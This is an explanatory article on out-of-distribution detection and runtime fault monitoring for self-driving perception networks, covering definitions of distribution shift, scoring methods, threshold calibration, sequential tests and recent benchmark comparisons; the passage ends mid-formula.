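# Out-of-distribution detection and runtime fault monitoring in self-driving perception

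## What does it mean for a sensor input to be out of distribution?

A self-driving car's perception software uses data from cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and other instruments to estimate where the vehicles, pedestrians and lane boundaries are. Much of this software now consists of neural networks, which engineers train on large collections of labelled recordings. An input is *out of distribution* (OOD) for a network if it does not come from the distribution that produced its training recordings, and *in-distribution* if it does. Networks tend to perform worse on data that do not resemble their training data, so a warning about an unfamiliar input might also serve as a warning about an unreliable output. Testing this idea requires a definition of "unfamiliar", and the research literature contains more than one.

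### A camera, a lidar and a fusion module

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a small system that illustrates the definitions. It has three perception modules: a camera-based detector that produces a list of obstacles from an image, a lidar-based detector that does the same from a cloud of 3D points, and a fusion module that merges the two lists. Each can produce a perception error, meaning an output that disagrees with the true scene. For example, the camera detector may miss a cyclist or label the cyclist a pedestrian. The fusion module may match a van detected by the camera with a bus detected by the lidar in the next lane, and report one obstacle instead of two.

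To train the camera detector, engineers collect images, have people draw a labelled box round each obstacle, and adjust the network's numerical weights until its boxes come close to the human ones. The images are a sample from a distribution, which is the whole pattern of scenes, weather, light and camera behaviour that the recording cars encountered. In this distribution, a hatchback on a dry street is common and a horse on a motorway is very rare. Developers often assume that the test images, and the images the car will encounter in use, are independent draws from this same distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption, and it does not hold on public roads.

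Once trained, the detector applies a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations to any pixel array of the right size, and an unfamiliar scene can't make any of those operations fail. Given an image of an overturned truck, it will finish on time without a software exception or hardware fault, but it may return an empty road. Antonante and colleagues therefore use "fault" for failures of the intended function as well as for crashes and broken hardware. They point to a similar division in the automotive standards, where ISO 26262 mostly concerns electronic systems and the later ISO 21448 deals mainly with risks from unexpected operating conditions.

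Whether an input is out of distribution depends on the training set, so the same scene can be out of distribution for one module and not for another. Images of an unlit road at night look quite different from the daytime images used to train a camera module, but lidar supplies its own light and returns much the same points as by day. The fusion module takes lists of detected obstacles rather than raw sensor data, so an out-of-distribution input for it would be an unusual combination of lists, such as a dozen obstacles from the lidar and none from the camera.

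### Kinds of shift

Hodge and colleagues describe the data by a joint probability over inputs *x* and labels *y*. In a *covariate shift*, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input, stays the same. Fog, for example, changes how a car looks in an image, but the car's correct label and position stay the same. Night driving is a covariate shift for a detector trained on daytime images, and so is a new camera. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) separates changes in outside conditions from sensor defects such as noise or shifted pixels, partly because a backup sensor can help with sensor defects.

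In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an evaluation of how Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving software responds to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the inquiry, by then an engineering analysis, was still gathering data in July 2026 on a possible failure to alert drivers in time. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* counts nine incidents, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust, and quotes the agency's finding that the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. None of this establishes that the conditions were out of distribution, because an image can be degraded without being unfamiliar. Fog can make an image both, but the agency calls these conditions common, and Tesla's training data may well contain plenty of fog.

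A *semantic shift* changes what the scene contains. An overturned truck belongs to a known class but appears in a pose missing from the training images. A dog crossing the road is harder for a network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, because the dataset has no dog class and the network therefore has no correct label to give. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog case "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for cases like the truck, or a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter coats. The broader sense, which covers both, is more convenient for driving because in either case the scene contains something the training data did not.

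Identifying the type of shift does not, however, explain why the system failed. In 2017 The Drive reported that Volvo's animal avoidance system, which the company had tested on moose in Sweden, failed on kangaroos in Australia. The system reportedly judged an animal's distance from where it appeared to stand on the ground, so a hopping kangaroo seemed farther away in mid-air and closer when it landed. Adding a "kangaroo" label would not have corrected these distance estimates.

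A distribution shift is a property of many frames together, while a single frame can only be more or less probable. An ordinary stream of images will occasionally include a very odd frame, such as one in which a plastic bag fills half the view, even though nothing about the road has changed. A fog bank or a scratched lens alters every frame for minutes or permanently. If a detector raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second will produce an alarm about every three seconds on average on a road where nothing is new, though the alarms will bunch because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. An alarm rate of 40% sustained for a minute is evidence of a shift.

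Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, consider a definition that applies only to sets of images. Under this definition, a set is out of distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold that the user fixes beforehand. Applying the definition to consecutive frames could reveal a loss of performance over time. But it depends on the model as well as the data, and they note that most OOD research addresses a different problem, which is judging one input at a time.

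### Three domains

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is specified to operate. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend et al., 2026) follows established taxonomies and divides these conditions into stationary elements such as road type and permanent signs, transient ones such as weather and light, and moving ones such as pedestrians. A car should engage its automation only inside the ODD. On an unmarked road where nobody has ensured reliable performance, for example, it should refuse to engage or begin a safe fallback.

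In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) define two further domains. They work on runway detection for landing aircraft, but the definitions also apply to roads. The *in-distribution set* contains every input from the same distribution as the training data. The *model scope* contains every input on which a given model is correct. Guérin and colleagues write the model scope as D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f is the model and Ω is an imaginary oracle that always returns the true answer. Two networks trained on the same images share an in-distribution set but usually have different scopes.

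A car's operational design domain (ODD) might cover daytime driving on paved roads in anything up to moderate fog, but exclude snow. Engineers might have trained its camera detector only on clear days.

| In the ODD? | In distribution? | In the model scope? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A hatchback ahead on a clear day; the detector places it correctly |
| Yes | Yes | No | A pedestrian beside a parked van on a clear day, a common sight in the training images; the detector misses her |
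| Yes | No | Yes | The same hatchback in light fog; the detector still places it correctly |
| Yes | No | No | An overturned truck across the lane; the detector reports no obstacle |
| No | No | Either | A street under fresh snow |

Dario and colleagues call the missed pedestrian an in-distribution error and the foggy hatchback a case of generalisation. They count both the fog and the truck as "OOD threats", meaning inputs that could cause a failure, whether or not they do. They class the snow as an ODD violation and don't consider whether the detector copes with it, because the model should not receive such an image.

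The table has no row for an input that is in distribution but outside the ODD, because Dario and colleagues place the in-distribution set inside the ODD. They say the two sets are unrelated in theory, but engineers generally collect training data to represent an ODD specified beforehand, as safety authorities recommend. They place the model scope inside the ODD too. In practice, training data can fall outside the ODD. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the runway dataset they used, about 64%, lay inside their ODD, and they removed the others before training. A self-driving developer would face the same problem if its recording cars drove all winter but its ODD excluded snow. Snow would then be in distribution, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise no alarm in conditions the car was not approved for.

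Hodge and colleagues classify inputs differently, using the example of a traffic-sign detector for a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the ODD, but in a part of it that the model covers poorly. They count a sign that the model failed to learn because of its training settings as OOD with respect to the model, whereas Dario and colleagues would call this an in-distribution error. The meaning of "model scope" is also unsettled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) places an input out of scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its predictions rely, regardless of whether the output is right.

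### Where the boundary lies

All these definitions assume that the in-distribution set has a clear boundary, but for images nobody can say where it is. Guérin and colleagues illustrate the problem with CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network that classifies 93.7% of the unaltered test images correctly. As they brighten the images, accuracy falls to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. No step marks the point where the images stop resembling the training data. A cutoff at 2 rejects images that the network still classifies correctly about 80% of the time, while a cutoff at 4 accepts images brightened by a factor of 3, which it misclassifies nearly half the time. Rain presents the same difficulty, because drizzle turns into downpour gradually and having some drizzle in a training set does not determine how much rain the set covers.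 At extreme brightness, even the label becomes doubtful. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a badly washed-out picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, and the definition of covariate shift assumes that it is.

Defining in-distribution images as those that lie between training images, as blends of them, does not give a useful boundary. Guérin and colleagues cite work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun showing that, in spaces with as many dimensions as an image has, even ordinary test images almost never meet this definition. Under it, only the training images themselves are indisputably in distribution.

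Researchers who build benchmarks therefore rely on convention, treating the test images that accompany a training set as in-distribution and choosing or creating other data to serve as the OOD set. Conventions differ on borderline cases such as adversarial inputs, which someone alters to cause an error. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines painted on a road so that a network mistakes them for a lane. Guérin and colleagues list such attacks among the kinds of OOD data in the literature, while Dario and colleagues class them as a source of in-distribution errors.

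Guérin and colleagues prefer the model scope, which they regard as unambiguous. That seems fair for the image classifiers in their experiments. But an obstacle detector returns boxes, and engineers must decide how far a box can be from the true one before it counts as wrong. The usual measure, intersection over union, divides the area that two boxes share by the area they cover together. If a predicted box matches the true one except that it is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, the ratio is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The prediction is correct at the common threshold of 0.5 but wrong at the 0.7 that Dario and colleagues chose for a safety-critical task. The scope is therefore unambiguous only once someone has set a threshold, and even then computing it requires the true answer, which a moving car does not have.

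### Monitors and their alarms

A *runtime monitor* checks another component's inputs, internal state or outputs during operation. An OOD detector is a runtime monitor that assigns each input an OOD score, higher for less familiar inputs, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

*Fault detection* means deciding whether anything is wrong, and *fault identification* means deciding what. Antonante and colleagues give each module and each output a list of failure modes, which are specified ways of being wrong that are either active or inactive at a given moment. Their small system has three modules and three outputs with one failure mode each, so it has 2⁶ = 64 possible states. Fault detection has to determine whether any failure mode is active, whereas fault identification has to find which of the 64 states holds. Identification is harder, but it is worth attempting because some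 faults matter much more than others. Missing a pedestrian straight ahead, for example, is more serious than misplacing a car on the far side of a divided highway. A single alarm about the camera image cannot identify the fault, which is why a diagnostic graph combines many checks.

Engineers judge a monitor's alarms by a few ratios. *Recall* is the share of faulty frames on which the monitor raises an alarm, *precision* is the share of its alarms that fall on faulty frames, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound frames on which it raises an alarm. (For the obstacle detector itself, recall is the share of real objects it finds and precision is the share of its boxes that match one.) Suppose that 50 frames in 1,000 contain a perception error and that the monitor raises 80 alarms, 30 of them on those frames. Its recall is 60%, its precision 37.5% and its false-alarm rate 50/950, or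 about 5%. Most of the alarms are false despite the low false-alarm rate because sound frames far outnumber faulty ones. The ratios also depend on whether the evaluator counts an alarm as correct when the frame was unfamiliar or when the output was wrong. The same 80 alarms could score quite differently under the two definitions, and many papers on OOD detection report only the score for unfamiliarity.

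## How does a detector score how unfamiliar an input is?

An OOD detector can score a camera image from its pixels alone, without running the perception module. It can also use the module's final outputs, the values in an intermediate layer, or the sensitivity of the outputs to the network's weights. Each of these sources leaves some kinds of unfamiliar input undetectable.

Researchers developed most scores for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and the formulas below are for these classifiers. Networks that return boxes, pixel labels or 3D objects need adapted versions. Most scores are *post-hoc*, meaning engineers add them to a finished network without retraining it.

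Researchers usually measure how well a score works by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

### Image statistics

Dario and colleagues use a simple input-only detector for runway images. They compute four properties of each training image: brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and edge amount (how much of the image consists of sharp transitions). They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities confined to a fixed interval, to each property and set the limits at extreme quantiles such as 1%. In operation, the monitor computes the same properties for each new image and raises an alarm if any lies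 outside its limits. For example, if nearly all training images had a brightness between 0.3 and 0.7, a night image at 0.08 would trigger an alarm.

This detector misses any change that doesn't affect the four numbers. The correct and incorrect rejections that Dario and colleagues report add up to an alarm rate of 19% on the unaltered test images, 95% on the same images with heavy artificial fog, and almost 100% with even mild random noise. But with a low or medium blur that imitates frosted glass, the alarm rate stayed between 19% and 20%. An overturned truck in ordinary daylight would probably go undetected too, since it barely changes the brightness or colour of the whole picture. Because the detector checks each property separately, it also can't detect an unusual combination of individually ordinary values.

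### Reconstruction and density

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Engineers train it only on familiar images, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the image *x* and its reconstruction *x′*, summed over all pixels: s(x) = ‖x − x′‖². Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Drawing several codes from this distribution gives several reconstructions of the same image, each with its own reconstruction error.

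Koutsoukos notes that these autoencoders reconstruct fine detail poorly, so a familiar street lined with trees could have a larger error than an unfamiliar but smooth scene. But a distant pedestrian who covers 1,000 pixels of a two-megapixel image contributes only 0.05% of the terms in the sum, so the autoencoder can reconstruct her entirely wrong without changing the score much. As a remedy, Koutsoukos multiplies the error by a saliency map, which marks the pixels that influence the monitored network's output. This reduces the effect of irrelevant foliage but also makes the score depend on the perception module. If the module's output does not respond to the pedestrian, the map will give her pixels little weight.

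In deep support vector data description (SVDD), engineers train a separate network φ to map familiar images close to a fixed point *c*, without reconstructing them. The score is the squared distance from that point, ‖φ(x) − c‖². A network that mapped every image to *c* would meet the training objective perfectly but detect nothing, so designers leave out components, such as bias terms, that make this solution easy. Koutsoukos combined SVDD with reconstruction on airport photographs, with aircraft and ground vehicles as the known classes and people as the unknown class, and obtained an AUROC of about 0.85.

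A detector can estimate the probability density p(x) of the training images directly and raise an alarm when it is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this density is only half of the necessary information. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *x* is out of distribution depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and the numerator is unknown. In their one-dimensional example, familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while unfamiliar data have mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same score, although only 2 is typical of the unfamiliar data, and its AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model that places the familiar mean far to the left ranks points by how far right they lie, and its AUROC is 0.921. It scores higher only because the unfamiliar data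 happen to lie to the right, which nobody would know in advance. With real images, Li and colleagues found that models with a better density estimate for photographs of faces were not consistently better at detecting photographs of other things.

### Network outputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

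p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The *maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the largest of the class probabilities p_c that a classifier's softmax outputs. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel introduced it as a baseline detector in 2017, and it remains the standard point of comparison. A low maximum is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar input, so the OOD score is 1 − max p_c.

Softmax discards some information, however. Suppose a classifier for cars, trucks and bicycles returns the logits (6, 1, 0) for one image and (2, −3, −4) for another. The second set is the first with 4 subtracted from every entry. This multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so both images have a top probability of 0.991. The *energy* score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, retains the difference. It uses the logarithm of the denominator:

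log-sum-exp(z) = ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

This gives 6.01 for the first image and 2.01 for the second. The energy is the negative of this value, so the second image gets the higher OOD score, −2.01 against −6.01. The score relies on the idea that training raises the logit of the correct class on familiar images, while an image with few features of any known class tends to produce lower logits throughout. The log-sum-exp also equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the top probability. When the classifier is confident, the second term is close to zero, so the energy is roughly the largest logit with its sign reversed.

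Both scores take little computation, but they measure uncertainty about which known label to choose. Li and colleagues distinguish this label uncertainty from uncertainty about whether the image is in distribution. A vehicle halfway between a van and a minibus may be common in the training data and still produce a low top probability. They tested this case with familiar photographs that contain objects of several known classes, and the output-based scores separated these from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A network can also give a confident answer about something new. For example, a network that has learned to separate cats from dogs may find a feature in an aeroplane that, among its training images, only dogs have. When Li and colleagues tested striped textures, which belonged to no known class, all the output-based scores performed about as well as chance.

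Later methods edit the network's internal values before computing the energy. ReAct clips unusually high values in the last hidden layer so a few extreme values can't produce a large logit on their own. ASH removes many of the values and rescales the rest, while SCALE rescales the values without removing any. How well these methods work depends on the typical pattern of these values, which varies with the training method.

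Outlier exposure retrains the network with extra images that belong to no known class, teaching it to assign equal probabilities to all classes for those images. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of new classes on most of their benchmarks. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images with a covariate shift, which still showed known classes but with a changed appearance. An obstacle detector trained in this way might raise more alarms in fog partly because it had become worse at detecting cars there.

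### Internal features

The layer before the logits produces a list of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers, the *feature vector* h(x). Feature-based detectors measure how far this vector lies from the feature vectors of the training images. Ordinary distance is a poor measure for this because some features vary much more than others. The *Mahalanobis distance*, which Kimin Lee and colleagues applied to OOD detection in 2018, takes this variation into account. Engineers compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared distance to the nearest class is

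d²(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a class has its mean at the origin and two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in Euclidean distance. For (2, 0), d² = 2²/4 = 1, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1, and many training images are that far from the mean. For (0, 2), d² = 2²/0.25 = 16, so its Mahalanobis distance is 4, which is very unusual for this class.

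The Mahalanobis method assumes that the features of each class form one roughly normal cloud, but real features often don't. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that the score can correlate strongly with the length of the feature vector, so unfamiliar images with short vectors were missed. Dividing every vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance brought the features closer to the assumed normal shape and made many of these images detectable. A *relative* Mahalanobis score instead subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all classes together, to reduce the influence of features that vary in every image.

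*Nearest-neighbour* scores make no assumption about the shape of the training distribution. The detector stores the training features and measures the distance from the new vector to its k-th nearest stored one. Suppose that half of the training images of trucks show the front and have a feature value of −3, while the other half show the back and have a value of +3. The mean is 0, so a new image with a value of 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the most familiar score possible, even though its nearest neighbour is 3 units away. The drawback of nearest-neighbour scores is that the car must store a large set of vectors and search it for every frame.

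*Box abstraction* records only the range of each feature. In the method of Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, engineers divide the training feature vectors into groups and find the smallest box that contains each group. The monitor raises an alarm if a new vector lies outside all the boxes, which it can check just by comparing each feature with stored minimum and maximum values. But a box can also contain combinations of values that never occurred in training. If two features always rise together from 0 to 10, the monitor still accepts a vector with 0 for one and 10 for the other.

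Dario and colleagues build their boxes from the logits of correct runway detections. Under the strongest random noise, this box monitor raised an alarm on only 13% of images, compared with 11% of unaltered images. The image-statistics monitor raised an alarm on every noisy image. The box monitor probably raised so few alarms because the runway detector found few or no runways in the noisy images, leaving it few or no logits to check.

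No distance measure can help if the network never learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, because nothing in training had required the network to tell them apart, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537. To roughly estimate the best possible result, they also trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples in advance. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, this classifier had an error of more than 5% on a difficult set of new classes.

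Keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but combinations that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. A developer who tuned the features to detect animals could therefore make the detector worse at detecting lost cargo.

### Uncertainty about the weights

*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which model is right, given a limited amount of training data. It differs from *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from ambiguity in the data and would remain however many recordings engineers collected. An *ensemble* estimates both. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and compare their answers. Write H for entropy, which is zero for a certain answer and largest when all answers are equally probable. The total uncertainty then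 splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

The second term on the right is the mutual information between the label and the weights, and it serves as the epistemic score. Suppose one network assigns a shape a 90% probability of being a pedestrian and a 10% probability of being a post, while a second network assigns the reverse. Their average is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.693. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, is 0.368. If both networks had assigned 50/50, the total entropy would still be 0.693, but the disagreement would be zero because the image itself is ambiguous. Only the disagreement in the first case suggests that the training data did not determine the label.

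Ensembles multiply the computation by the number of networks, which is a serious problem in a car. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) estimates epistemic uncertainty from a single trained network. Before deployment, the method approximates the Fisher information matrix, which describes the directions of change in the weights that most affect the predictions on the training data. The full matrix has a row and a column for every weight and is far too large to store, so the method uses *matrix sketching*, which keeps only the most important directions. The training data leave the network's behaviour largely undetermined in the other directions, so an image gets a high score if the output for it depends strongly on them. The method also works for networks that estimate quantities such as distance, which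 have no softmax probability. In the paper's own tests, it detected unfamiliar inputs at least as well as existing methods, with less computation.

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is still the wrong quantity. As the amount of familiar data grows, the plausible sets of weights become more alike and their predictions disagree less, even on images of things that never appeared in training. Their classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they added training data. This is a drawback for a company that collects new recordings every day. The objection is weaker if the purpose is to find familiar classes in rare conditions, where more data should reduce the uncertainty.

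### Input novelty and model behaviour

Dario and colleagues distinguish scores that use only the input from scores that use the monitored network's features or outputs. Features and outputs depend on both the image and how the network processes it, so a high Mahalanobis score can mean either that the image is unfamiliar or that the network processed an ordinary image badly. The score alone does not show which. They therefore reserve the term "OOD monitor" for detectors that use the input or additional data about its context. They classify MSP, energy, ReAct, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and box abstraction as monitors of the model scope, and argue that researchers should judge them by whether they find errors.

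In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) give evidence on how much the scores mix the two. They applied 21 detectors to each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that differed only in training method. For three of the detectors, they report how well the score separates unfamiliar images from familiar images that the network classified correctly, unfamiliar images from familiar images that it misclassified, and correct from incorrect classifications among familiar images. GRAM, the third of these detectors, uses statistics of the values in many layers of the network. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

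| Score | Unfamiliar against correctly classified | Unfamiliar against misclassified | Misclassified against correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

The MSP results support Dario and colleagues' classification. MSP is poor at distinguishing an unfamiliar image from a familiar one that the network got wrong, so an MSP alarm could easily mean either. GRAM does not fit the classification. It uses the network's internal values, but its score is unrelated to whether the network classified a familiar image correctly. Calling GRAM a monitor of the model scope would suggest that it can find the network's errors, an ability it did not show in this test.

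Input-only scores partly share this problem. Image statistics don't depend on a neural network, but they can't detect new content such as an overturned truck. Dario and colleagues accept that detecting new content requires a method complex enough to interpret the image, which in practice means another neural network. An alarm from an autoencoder may then reflect a failure of the autoencoder. But the autoencoder's failures have a different origin from the perception module's, so its alarm can still be useful as independent evidence.

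### Setting the threshold

Developers normally set a detector's alarm threshold on familiar data, because they can't collect a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. They set aside a *calibration set* of images not used for training, compute each image's score, and choose the threshold so that a fixed share of the scores exceed it. Using the training images would make the threshold too low, because an autoencoder or classifier tends to fit them more closely than new images. In his airport experiment, Koutsoukos trained on 23,403 images and kept 5,841 for calibration, so a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would lie just below the 292 highest calibration scores.

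Researchers usually set a detector to accept 95% of familiar images, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. At 30 frames a second, that means an average of 1.5 false alarms per second. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) applies this convention to object detectors, including some trained on the BDD100k collection of driving images. The associated metric, "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" (FPR@95), has a confusing name because the literature treats "familiar" as the positive class. It is a miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts.

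A *conformal p-value* expresses the same comparison as a probability. Suppose that the calibration set has 999 images and that 9 of them have a score at least as high as that of a new image. Counting the new image among the candidates gives

p = (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01

This is because, if the new image is familiar and all 1,000 scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to hold any position in the ranking. Its chance of being among the ten highest is therefore 10 in 1,000. Koutsoukos uses the plain fraction, 9/999, which is almost the same here. The difference matters when no calibration score is as high as the new one, because the plain fraction is then 0, while the corrected formula gives 0.001, the smallest value that 999 examples can support.

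If the monitor raises an alarm whenever p is at most 0.01, its false-alarm rate on exchangeable familiar data is at most 1%. This holds for any score and any distribution of images, which is why the method appeals to safety engineers. But the 1% limit applies to the average over all the calibration sets engineers might have drawn. With one particular set of 999 images, the long-run rate will typically lie between 0.5% and 1.7%, and a larger set would narrow this range.

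The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which is easily violated. If the limits in the image-statistics monitor of Dario and colleagues cut off 1% of the training images at each end of each of its four properties, the monitor should flag at most about 8% of similar images. It flagged 19% of the unaltered test images, which showed 79 runways absent from the training set. The new runways may not be the only cause of the excess, because some of those images were also outside the operational design domain and the fitted curves may have been imperfect. A car company that calibrates in one city and drives in another should expect a similar discrepancy.

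The calculation doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect unfamiliar inputs. A detector that ignored the image and returned a random number as its score would still produce valid p-values. It would raise an alarm on 1% of familiar frames, which is the intended false-alarm rate, but also on only 1% of frames showing overturned trucks.

### Accumulating evidence over frames

A p-value of 0.05 on one frame is weak evidence that the input is unfamiliar, but twenty in a row may be strong evidence. A *martingale test* combines p-values across frames in a way that resembles betting. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by ε·p^(ε−1) for each p-value, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, which is 5 for p = 0.01, 1 for p = 0.25 and 0.5 for p = 1. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for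 familiar data, the average factor is 1, so the expected stake stays at 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. Three independent p-values of 0.01 would raise it to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which is strong evidence that the inputs are unfamiliar.

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Cai and Koutsoukos avoid choosing ε by averaging the result over all its values:

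M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε·pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

For three p-values of 0.01, this gives about 165. They tested the method on an emergency braking system in a driving simulator, where the training images had a rain setting between 0 and 20 on a scale that goes up to 100. Their deep SVDD detector computes one p-value per frame and multiplies the factors over a sliding window of recent frames. Their autoencoder version instead draws several reconstructions of the same frame and computes a p-value for each. It then passes the resulting M to a *cumulative sum* test:

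S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + M_{t−1} − δ)

The constant δ keeps S from growing on familiar data, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ. With δ = 10 and τ = 35, one value of M = 30 raises S from 0 to 20, and ordinary frames then bring it back down. Two such values in a row raise S to 40 and trigger the alarm.

Consecutive video frames are not independent, which strains the assumptions behind these methods. Suppose a familiar street with slightly unusual shadows gets a p-value of 0.1, as one familiar frame in ten should. With ε = 0.5, each such frame multiplies the stake by 1.58. A camera at 30 frames a second records eleven nearly identical frames in about a third of a second, and by then the stake has passed 150, although the frames show only one mildly unusual event. On independent familiar frames, the stake would reach that level with a probability below 1%.

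Koutsoukos acknowledges that the p-values from successive frames may not be independent or evenly spread. He argues that if the camera records much faster than the scene changes, the frames within a short window differ mainly by random noise and are therefore approximately exchangeable. This makes the frames exchangeable with one another, but the p-values compare them with the calibration images, and eleven pictures of the same street do not resemble eleven random draws from that set.

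The autoencoder version has a similar weakness. Koutsoukos treats the p-values of the different reconstructions as independent, but they all come from one frame, and a frame that is hard to rebuild tends to make all the errors large. In both versions, the martingale is still a reasonable way to give more weight to persistent oddness, but its threshold has to be set from recorded drives because the theoretical 1% no longer applies.

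### Current rankings

No score is best in general, and recent comparisons disagree about which is best on average. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight image classifiers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their 655 unfamiliar images are unusually hard. They come from ImageNet's own validation set, but experts found that they show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled "electric ray". Mahalanobis++ or its relative variant missed the fewest unfamiliar images on six of the eight classifiers. The lowest miss rate, with the threshold at the usual 95%, was 64.4%. Other collections are easier. With one of the eight classifiers, the best detector for each collection missed between 1.2% and 48.2% of the unfamiliar images. A car developer should probably expect worse,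 because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 detectors after seeing the results, and a developer would have to choose one beforehand.

Krumpl and colleagues reach a different ranking. Across their 56 versions of ResNet-50, SCALE had the best average position among 21 detectors, at 5.15, with GRAM close behind at 6.54. Their tests differed in using one network design and more conventional unfamiliar images, and in including older Mahalanobis scores but not Mahalanobis++. They also found that the ranking depended heavily on how the network was trained. The pairing of detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor alone. SCALE and ReAct did especially well on the standard version of ResNet-50, on which their designers had probably developed them, but were less reliable on versions trained with modern methods. Guglielmo and Masana (2026),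 in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also report inconsistent results for methods that edit internal values, and trace them to differences in how those values are distributed. For a network with an unusual training history, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics.

A detector can also combine several scores. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a combination outperformed existing post-hoc methods in its tests. When Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to MSP, the sum helped with some networks and datasets but gave no clear advantage on others. A combination can help only where its scores fail on different images, and they all fail when the network has no feature that distinguishes the new object.

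The lowest miss rate in the study by Rozumnyi and colleagues came from a different kind of score, which uses a vision–language model. Such a model converts images and phrases into vectors that engineers can compare directly. The detector measures how similar the image is to the names of the known classes and to a list of other names, and converts each similarity into a weight a = exp(similarity/0.01). It then calculates the known classes' share of the total weight:

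share = Σ a(known names) / [Σ a(known names) + Σ a(other names)]

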